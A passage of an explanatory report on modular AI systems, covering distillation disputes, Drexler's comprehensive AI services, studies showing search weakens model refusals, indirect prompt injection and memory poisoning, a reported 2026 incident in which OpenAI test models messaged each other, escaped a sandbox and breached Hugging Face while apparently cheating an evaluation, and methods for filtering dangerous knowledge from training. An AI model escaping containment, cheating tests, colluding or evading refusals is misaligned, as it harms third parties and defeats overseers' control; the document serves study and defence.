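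OneGen, a design from researchers with China's Ant Group, does something similar for retrieval by having the core model produce the vectors itself, without a separate embedding model. This saves work, and OneGen performed competitively in tests. In 2025, Schiestle and Imbrie found no evidence that it had been widely adopted. Wide adoption would make core models harder to replace, because a builder who switched to another model would have to convert every stored document into vectors again. Companies that sell embedding models would also lose business.

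The developer that does the training usually gains most, because it gets a technique that outsiders have already tested and can put it into every copy of its model. Users get a simpler product, often at a lower cost. Outside builders lose if their product consisted mainly of the technique.

Schiestle and Imbrie are more hopeful. They argue that people who can't afford to train a frontier model can still influence what goes into one, and that some benefit from doing so. For example, researchers at the Center for AI Safety found a way to steer a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. They turned this into a training method that blocks harmful output, and founded a company called Gray Swan. Schiestle and Imbrie want governments to pay for computing power so that more outsiders can do this work.

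O'Reilly worries about builders losing control. He cites the developer Drew Breunig, who observes that each new version of the leading models has more of its behaviour fixed in the weights, where outsiders can't edit it. Breunig has started using the open-weight models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better inside his own harness. His complaint is mainly about closed models, since a builder can fine-tune an open-weight model to change unwanted behaviour, though that takes more skill and computing power than editing a prompt.

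### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation can move capability from a closed model to one that someone else owns. A developer sends the closed model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers, without needing the closed model's weights. The new model is an imperfect copy, and a smaller network can pick up behaviors that don't suit it, as Liu and colleagues' small model did when it learned to skip searches. But the developer gets a model with many of the original's skills without repeating the research behind them.

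Few people object when a company distils its own models or has permission to distil someone else's. The dispute is about closed models whose terms forbid customers from training competing models on the output. In its statement on Cursor, OpenAI complains that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

The first argument for such terms is that a customer who accepts them has made a promise. Developers also spend heavily on research, and they would have less reason to do so if a competitor could get the results by paying for some answers. They might respond by offering their best models to fewer people. A distilled model may also lack the safeguards of the original.

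One argument against AI developers forbidding customers to train competing models is that the developers trained their own closed models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Stanger notes that AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) increased their use of the Wikimedia Foundation's bandwidth by 50% while fewer people visited Wikipedia. OpenAI's position is also awkward because it has indirectly used Google's search results. Another argument is that if every leading developer forbids this, a handful of companies can restrict who competes with them.

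The argument from consent is strong against xAI, which accepted OpenAI's terms and imposes similar ones on its own customers, but much weaker against someone who trains on AI-written text from the public web and never agreed to any terms. Even if the charge of hypocrisy is fair, a customer is still bound by the contract. The charge is a better argument for changing the law, for example by limiting what a dominant developer can put in its terms, than for ignoring existing terms.

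Closed developers also have practical defences against distillation. They can hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, so that others can train only on the final answers. They can also watch for suspicious patterns of questions or limit access. All of these slow the spread of capability, but limiting access also shuts out customers who never intended to distil the model. None fully prevents distillation as long as the developer sells useful answers.

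### Whether modular design spreads power

O'Reilly argues that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for a better one, whatever the licence on any single part. His example is the early web. In the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft tried to win the market for web servers, the programs that send pages to browsers, by building in as many features as they could. The free Apache server stayed small and let anyone add to it, and within a few years it was the most popular by far. O'Reilly thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating Netscape and Microsoft's mistake.

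Components are plentiful. O'Reilly cites a survey of more than 24,600 open-source AI projects, and a public-private partnership called Current AI has so far raised about $400 million to support work such as an AI product made entirely from open parts. Stanger goes further and proposes giving public libraries their own small AI systems, trained on local records and answerable to a local board. She estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Her main evidence that this could work is Taiwan's success with online public consultation, which shows that citizens can deliberate well about technology but doesn't show that a library can run a good AI system.

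Stanger also emphasizes the opposing case, arguing that at the leading developers the same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure and sets the rules for using it. Moving the computation onto a laptop changes little if the agent there runs under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. Schiestle and Imbrie add that model developers have some features of a natural monopoly, such as very high costs and barriers to entry. But they see a way out in the example of electricity companies, which also needed enormous investment, while most of the profit from electrification went to the businesses that used the power.

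Large companies can also buy the builders who succeed. Cursor, one of the best examples of an independent company that grew quickly by combining other companies' models, now belongs to the owner of xAI. Google already has a leading core model, a cloud business, a search index that others can't easily rent, and the email and documents of a great many users.

Both arguments are right about some tasks. The bank could run its mortgage assistant on an open-weight model with a free harness and its own notes, and several search companies could supply this week's interest rate, so no single supplier has much power over it. By contrast, Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June 2026 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An organisation that needed that level of skill had one supplier, and the government could cut off access in an evening. Power over a system tends to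 lie with whoever owns the part that the task needs and nobody else can supply. For the most demanding work, that part is still usually the core model and the computing power behind it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide how far this holds:

- **What happens after a cutoff.** If Cursor's customers stay and do equally good work without OpenAI's models, then core models are easier to replace than the second argument assumes. Records from Fable 5's 19-day absence could answer the same question for Anthropic's customers.
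- **How well a fully replaceable system performs.** Researchers could build one from open-weight models and free tools, then compare it with the best single-company product on the same tasks and budget. They would have to repeat this as new models appear, because a gap that closes once may open again.
- **Where the money goes.** If independent builders keep a growing share of what customers spend on AI, modularity is spreading economic power. If most of it passes through to a few model and cloud companies, the number of builders matters much less.
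- **Who gets refused.** *MCP in Practice* suggests that the operators of popular servers and APIs should publish their usage figures, limits and refusals. Without such records, outsiders learn about a refusal mainly when it affects a company as well known as Cursor.
- **Whether people can leave.** A right to export memory means little if the next assistant can't use the file. A fair test would measure how much worse a new assistant performs for someone who has just switched, with and without their old notes.

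## How search, tools and memory change the safety of a core model

The owner of each part of a system decides what that part may do and what records it keeps, so builders can control a modular system in ways they can't control a bare core model. But search engines and saved notes give the model text that its developer never tested it with, and tools let it act on that text. Even an ordinary web search can make a model more likely to answer requests it would normally refuse.

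### What builders gain from separate parts

The harness in the bank's mortgage assistant can log every search, file read and calculation. If a customer gets a wrong figure, staff can check whether the error came from the interest rate, the saved notes or the formula. A model that recalls a rate and works out the payment by itself leaves no such record.

The bank can also follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The search engine needs a query about interest rates but not the customer's name. The code interpreter needs no internet connection. The assistant can read one customer's notes but has no tool for moving money. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so if that software has no flaws, they hold even when the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

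Staff can also open the saved notes, correct a wrong loan amount, or delete everything about a customer who leaves. A customer could keep the notes on her own computer, though a rented core model would still receive any note the harness loads into its context.

Logs and permissions only help if people use them well. A log shows what the model requested but not why, and someone has to read it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents had evidence of the error but did not act on it. People may miss such evidence too, since anyone who has to approve hundreds of steps a day will probably stop reading them.

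### Drexler's case for services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took the argument for separate parts much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own and improves itself until it surpasses people. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he described a service as something a system does for someone with bounded time and resources, which would include translating a document or designing a machine part.

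His argument has three steps:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task requires every ability.
2. When people want something new, a service that develops AI systems can build a system for it.
3. A large enough collection of services could therefore do everything a general agent could, without any one system that both improves itself and acts in the world.

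Developers could restrain each component by limiting the information it receives, restarting it from a saved state so that it retains nothing from earlier tasks, training it only on material for its task, and testing it separately before connecting it to anything else. They could also have independent systems compete to find faults in one another's work. Drexler expects pressure for efficiency to help, because a component optimised for a narrow job would have no spare computing time for unrelated plans such as world domination.

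Drexler later adapted the idea to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models propose plans, and other models criticise them. People use these criticisms to choose a plan, and they set a budget and a schedule. Different agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems monitor the results and recommend changes. A single agent could keep its plan internal, but here the planner has to hand its plan to other systems in a form they can interpret, which people can usually read too. Drexler accepts that a single agent suits quick, narrow jobs such as driving.

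His more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* takes the same position on superintelligent abilities, which he thinks people can steer through structured workflows. In his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he says people don't have to trust systems smarter than themselves.

### Objections and replies

Nate Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that a collection of AI services won't be able to do the hardest work if every service is too limited to have general intelligence. He adds that if one service does have it, developers still have to make that service safe, which was the original problem.

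Drexler allows a model of any ability to fill any of the roles. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence", he writes in *The Open Agency Model*. This answers the first half of the dilemma but only part of the second, because a very capable planner could still write a plan with a hidden harmful effect. The arrangement is then safe only if the critics find the effect and report it.

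The critics might not report a flaw if they cooperate with the planner. Eric Drexler answers this worry in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts. Large human conspiracies are hard to keep together because someone defects, and Drexler thinks that deliberately making AI systems different from one another can almost guarantee that they fail to cooperate against people. But this variety may be hard to get, because Iyengar found that a second model tended to fail on the same problems as the first. Critics that share the planner's blind spots can miss a flaw without conspiring.

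One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that a system with people making decisions at several points would be too slow to stop a hostile AI and too expensive for much ordinary work. A defender of the idea estimated that it would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Drexler thinks merging the stages would save little, because large projects already separate planning, approval and auditing. Kim and colleagues found that dividing the work helped with financial analysis but not with planning, which suggests that this depends on the task.

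The same reader argued that well-behaved parts can still form a badly behaved whole, for example if they all compete for larger budgets. Drexler had already conceded in 2019 that combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected ways, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He argued that developers could learn to avoid troublesome combinations, and that this would be easier than confining a single agent working against them. He also expected somebody to build general agents unless others prevented it, because good services would make such agents easier to build.

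Today's products only partly fit Drexler's picture. Language models have turned out to be very general, and a coding agent such as Codex plans, acts and checks its work in one loop. The port of Bun, which used separate writers and reviewers, was closer to an open agency. It shows that this arrangement can work on a project with good automatic checks, but it can't show whether the arrangement would restrain a model trying to get around it.

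### What search does to refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with things like crimes, weapons and harassment, and researchers often call models trained this way aligned. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested whether models still refuse when they can look things up. They gave requests to four small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini, first without retrieval and then with access to Wikipedia or the web. They also tested copies of the open-weight models that had been altered to remove the internal patterns that produce refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in one of two sets of harmful requests, with margins of error as large as 12 points.

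| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety instructions | No retrieval, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 | – |

All five models refused less often with retrieval. The safety instructions were to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards. These instructions restored most of the lost refusals in three models and none in the other two. With web search, Llama refused almost as rarely as its altered copy did without search.

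A model that stops refusing a request doesn't always give a dangerous answer. GPT-4o-mini refused 18 percentage points less often with web search, but its average safety score on the same requests fell only from 4.59 to 4.06 out of 5. Search also didn't clearly change the safety of answers to 250 harmless requests.

Yu and colleagues then varied the search itself, using Llama with Wikipedia. A single retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety. Searching four times and retrieving ten documents each time reduced safety only slightly more. Queries that found the right documents about three times as often didn't restore the refusals. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may turn the model's task from judging a request into summarising material, or that the instructions to search and answer may outweigh the safety training.

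### Training a model to search safely

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found a similar problem and reduced it with further training. They let models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per request. The paper reports that search agents produced harmful outputs up to twice as often as the same models without search, but its results vary more than this suggests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful instructions.

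| Model | No search | Can search | Trained to answer questions with search | Trained with SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 7.9 | – | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.2 | – | – |

The rate rose almost sixfold for Mistral-NeMo and did not rise for the largest Qwen model. Training that rewarded only correct answers made the two smaller Qwen models better at using search and more dangerous. A builder who trains a small core to search more, as Liu and colleagues did, should therefore retest its refusals afterwards.

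SafeSearch mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests during training. The model earns a reward for correct answers to ordinary questions. On harmful requests, it earns more for a safe answer that offers some legitimate help than for a flat refusal, and loses points for an unsafe answer. It also gains a little for each safe search query and loses 3.5 times as much for each unsafe one. Compared with training for correct answers alone, this reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful answers by over 90% on all three sets of harmful requests, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The smaller model improved less, and still gave harmful answers to 49% of requests that used role-play and other tricks to get around refusals.

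Filters outside the model helped much less. Blocking unsafe queries reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36% to 31%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 35%. So the model often gave harmful answers even when all its documents were safe.

### Why a page of warnings can make the answer worse

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran a set of experiments called AgentREVEAL. They collected 1,405 real web pages on the subjects of 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (argues against the harm) to 5 (helps with it). They then gave eight open-weight models the requests in different ways. In one version, the software put the page directly into the prompt. In another, the model received the request with a link and had to call a tool to fetch the page. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full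 help with the harm).

| Model | No page | Page in the prompt | Page fetched with a tool | Fetched page that opposes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.32 |
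| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.25 |

Most of the increase came from having the page. Fetching it with a tool raised the average score by a further 0.19 points, from 2.47 to 2.66, but only five of the eight models improved. Llama's result is hard to interpret because 47% of its runs with the tool contained a tool request but no answer.

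Most surprisingly, pages that warned against the harm or argued against it raised the average score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25 (last column). This doesn't mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. The score rose in seven models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five.

Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a harmful subject activates related knowledge already in the model's weights, whether or not the page opposes the harm. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it received a page of emergency advice for fire wardens, and then wrote a detailed one. The harmful details in such answers were often not on the page. When the researchers hid the words specific to the subject, the model refused again, even though the text opposing the harm remained. Pages on unrelated subjects had almost no effect, with an average score of 1.72. The problem is hard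 to avoid because search engines are designed to find relevant pages.

The tool seems to add a second effect, which Nawal and colleagues call commitment bias. Once the model has acted on a harmful request by fetching a page for it, it is less likely to refuse. They tested this by asking the model to fetch the page first and giving it the harmful request only in the next message. The average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, and it fell in seven of the eight models. A harmless extra message produced only about a third of the improvement, so the order mattered more than the additional chance to refuse. A builder could use the same order in a harness without retraining the model, although the score was still well above the average of 1.80 without a page.

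Other defences also left part of the problem:

- **Filtering pages.** A safety model flagged only 39% of the pages that directly helped with a harm.
- **Shortening pages.** With summaries in place of full pages, the average score was still 0.58 points above the score without retrieval. With only the most relevant passages, it was 0.88 points above.
- **Filtering answers.** This removed most of the harmful answers but wrongly blocked 21–25% of acceptable ones.
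- **Judging the request and page together.** The filter caught 86% of harmful pairs and wrongly blocked none of 488 harmless ones. When a neutral request for a summary replaced the harmful request, it caught only 35%, so it was mainly detecting the wording of the request.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

All three studies relied mainly on small models, and larger ones usually did better. Search had little effect on harmful answers from Zhan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages of warnings raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.18 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But Yu and colleagues found some loss of safety in every size of Gemma they tested, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

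Nawal and colleagues also tested six stronger models. Pages of warnings raised the average scores of all six, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused nearly everything. The scores of two Gemini Flash models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Fetching the page before giving the request helped five of the models but made DeepSeek-V3 worse. A builder therefore can't assume that a defence for one core model will work with another.

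None of the studies tested models as strong as the leading ones of late 2026, so they can't show how much search weakens the safety of those models. The results are more relevant to people who run small open-weight models on their own machines. These people may also have to do the safety training that a large developer would provide. Search can also supply dangerous text that a developer deliberately left out of the training data, a problem discussed in the next section.

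### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Yu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an aligned model produced more harmful answers with a safe retrieval system than it did alone, even though nobody had tampered with either part. An attacker can also exploit the connections between parts.

Search can expose a core model to instructions hidden in web pages, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. The model receives the builder's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, and it can confuse text it should obey with text it should only read. A page about mortgage rates, for example, might contain an instruction for AI assistants to do something the customer never wanted. The search engine is working correctly when it returns this page, because the page is relevant, and the model was trained to follow instructions.

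A false entry in memory can cause harm for longer than a misleading page, which normally affects one task. If the assistant saves a false claim from the page, the harness may load it months later as if the customer had said it. A false note can score as well as a true one in retrieval, and a small core is less likely to detect the mistake, as Ponkshe and colleagues' tests suggest. Saving the source of every note would at least let the bank find and delete everything that came from a bad page.

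People can also divide a harmful job into pieces that look harmless. Each piece may be a question that a chemist or programmer would routinely ask, so a model that receives only that piece has no reason to refuse. A filter that judges each call separately will let all of them through. Least privilege can make this misuse harder to detect, because a part that receives less information is less likely to recognise the job's purpose. If the pieces go to models from several companies, perhaps nobody sees the whole job.

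Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. An assistant can leak private notes only if it can both read them and send information out. If it has both permissions, it could leak the notes after reading a page with hidden instructions. A builder who checks ten tools one at a time hasn't checked the 45 pairs or 120 groups of three that they form.

Careful design can remove some of these combinations. The bank could use a separate model with no access to customers' notes to read web pages, and have the harness accept only a number between 0 and 20 from it. A number in that range can't carry hidden instructions, though it could still be the wrong interest rate. The assistant would be less useful because it couldn't explain anything else on the page. Nawal and colleagues mention more flexible methods, such as tracking where each piece of information came from and enforcing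 written policies on what an agent may do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the open-weight models people download. Hugging Face reported the breach. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

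OpenAI had been testing how well the two models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, internal-only research model that did much of the work. The models ran as agents in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The sandbox had access to an internal server for software packages. In May, agents had used this server to message one another, which nobody had intended. In July, they used a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that the models were trying to cheat.

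The package server was an ordinary, legitimate tool, but it gave the agents a way to communicate and a way out. The messages are also relevant to Drexler's argument about collusion, because the agents communicated in a way their developer hadn't planned. However, they ran on only two models from one company and lacked the deliberate variety that Drexler recommends.

OpenAI says the guardrails around its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If this is right, the same models, with the same weights, would have been safer in a product than in the laboratory. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the claim fits the rest of the evidence that a model's safety depends on the system around it.

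One lesson OpenAI draws is that security controls have to be independent of one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both rely on the same server, a flaw in that server can defeat them both, and the chance of both failing may be close to one in 100.

OpenAI plans to tighten access to its research network, isolate running agents more strictly, test its defences regularly and monitor the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit", which suggests that its tests should give a model an acceptable way to stop. A stronger model may find flaws in a sandbox that earlier models and human testers missed, so the sandbox needs new tests before it is used with that model.

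## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the core model

A sandbox restricts a model's actions and refusal training makes it decline some requests, but neither removes what the model has learned. Some researchers are trying to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. If a system can keep facts outside its core model, a developer could share a general core with everyone and restrict access only to the dangerous knowledge. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could get a version that includes advanced virology, while everyone else gets one without it.

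Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it helps with both beneficial and harmful work. Virology helps people develop vaccines, but it could also help someone make a disease more dangerous. A developer who removes virology from every copy of a model loses both uses.

The idea is especially attractive for open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals or run it without the developer's filters. But if the weights never contained the dangerous knowledge, removing these safeguards won't reveal it, and an attacker has to get it elsewhere.

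### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is data filtering, in which the developer removes text on chosen subjects before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They used a public set of harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, such as virology and laboratory methods, as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which they did not test directly.

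Their filter has two stages:

1. **A keyword list.** A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant, and a second check cut the list to 6,178 terms. Software searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data, which was the case for 92% of the 410 million documents in the main phase of training.
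2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the documents that the first stage flagged and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The software removes those above a set threshold and keeps the rest.

The keyword search takes very little computation, and it leaves only a small part of the data for the classifier to read. The classifier is needed because the keyword list is crude. The list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and on a labelled test set it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were harmless. Filtering all the data this way added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

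The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. Each biology question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. In one version of the test, the model receives all four options together, and in the other, it rates each answer without the others in its context.

| Filter | Biology, options together | Biology, options separate | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
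| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last phase of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were presented separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They scored higher when the options were presented together, which may be partly because the answers contained clues. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading the question, but some clues probably remained.

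O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models' average scores on the general tests ranged from 0.5 points below the unfiltered model's to 1.8 points above it. These tests cover common sense, reading and general knowledge, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. A filter that removes millions of harmless scientific documents could still make a model worse at advanced medical work, which tests like these would not detect.

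### How much further training it takes to restore the knowledge

Earlier safeguards for open-weight models rarely survived more than a few hundred steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because training a finished model to withhold knowledge leaves that knowledge mostly intact. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

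Filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but probably not the effects of filtering.

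But 300 million tokens is very little, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attack would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

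They think getting good training text would be the harder part for an attacker. The biology papers they used came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its data sets and tests. Those papers are fairly harmless, and assembling a collection of dangerous material might take much more expertise. Nobody knows how good such a collection has to be, so reversing the filter could cost anywhere from $50 to far more than most people could afford.

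Filtering training data works for knowledge but doesn't seem to work for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because knowledge can be filtered more precisely. A scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anything. A filtered model therefore still needs refusal training for everything outside the removed subject.

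They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding rewritten papers full of false biology. This had little effect on most attacks and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false papers exposed the models to the vocabulary.

### The open-book test

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the context. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper summaries. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the summary. The models then answered them "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the summary in the context.

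The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test. The filtered models could still use facts in text they were given, so a search engine or a folder of papers could supply what filtering had removed. Retrieval lets a model answer questions from a staff handbook in the same way.

Adding circuit breaking helped here. Models with both safeguards resisted answering the biology questions even when the text they were given contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book summaries, which someone with the weights can carry out.

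The test was easy for the models because each answer was in a single short passage. A real project would require finding many documents, judging which are right and combining them. Ponkshe and colleagues' small models with search were good at single facts but poor at combining several, so a weak filtered model with a search engine might still be of little help with a difficult subject. Stronger models are much better at this, so retrieval probably restores more of the knowledge that filtering removed from them.

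O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model would add little by finding information that a person could find directly with a search engine. This is true for a single fact but less convincing for a whole field, because a capable model can read hundreds of papers and explain them to someone who could not follow any of them.

### Selective gradient masking

Filtering also depends on correct labels. A dangerous document labeled as safe stays in the training data, and useful text often mentions dangerous subjects in passing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes selective gradient masking, which trains on all the text but controls where in the network the unwanted knowledge goes.

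Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. It is named after the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to work out how to change each weight. When the text is about the unwanted subject, the whole network is used to make predictions, but the software sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part, so only that part changes. When the text is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

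Shilov and colleagues first tried this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million Spanish tokens. Almost everything it had learned from the unlabelled text had gone into the reserved part. Researchers call this absorption: once that part has begun to specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes the same weights, with or without a label.

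They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had lost more biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, though it needed about 5% more computation to reach that level. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the stricter filter and seven times as many as for a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Wikipedia biology isn't dangerous, and the models were tiny. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness as filtering when someone supplies the missing information in the context.

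### How GRAM separates subjects

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version with virology and another without it has to train two models, which would be extremely expensive for the largest ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea of a removable part to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

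1. The developer sorts the training text into a general set and one set for each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues chose virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text.
2. In every layer of the network, the developer treats the ordinary feed-forward part as a core block and adds a small module beside it for each subject. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core block.
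3. On general text, the core block and the other shared weights make the predictions and learn from them. One time in five, the software also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
4. On virology text, the core block and the virology module make the predictions together. The virology module always learns from the result, while the shared weights learn from it only half the time. The other three modules stay off.
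5. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, or delete it.

In symbols, the output of each of these layers is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If virology is the second block and the only subject switched on, the formula reduces to h_out = E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in). With four modules there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, all from one training run.

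GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, except that the developer's labels rather than a trained gate determine which module learns. DeepSeek's Engram tables, by contrast, have no separate compartment for a subject such as virology.

### How well GRAM works

Roland and colleagues measured what a model had lost by comparing it with a standard model, the baseline, trained on all the text. They recorded how well the baseline predicted text on each subject as its training progressed. The compute ratio is the point in the baseline's training at which it was as good as the model being tested, divided by the length of the whole run:

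compute ratio = L⁻¹(model's loss) / L⁻¹(baseline's final loss)

Loss measures prediction error, and L⁻¹ converts a loss into the training step at which the baseline reached it. If the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60,000, that model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and 0 on everything removed.

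The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. In one test, the models continued a story about a boy who hears a whirring noise outside before dawn. In GRAM's version, the boy found a small glowing alien when the aliens module was on and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The table gives average compute ratios for GRAM and three alternatives. The last column shows the result after a small amount of fine-tuning to restore the removed topics.

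| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering, with a separate model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with a fine-tuned add-on for each topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Removal from a finished model | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

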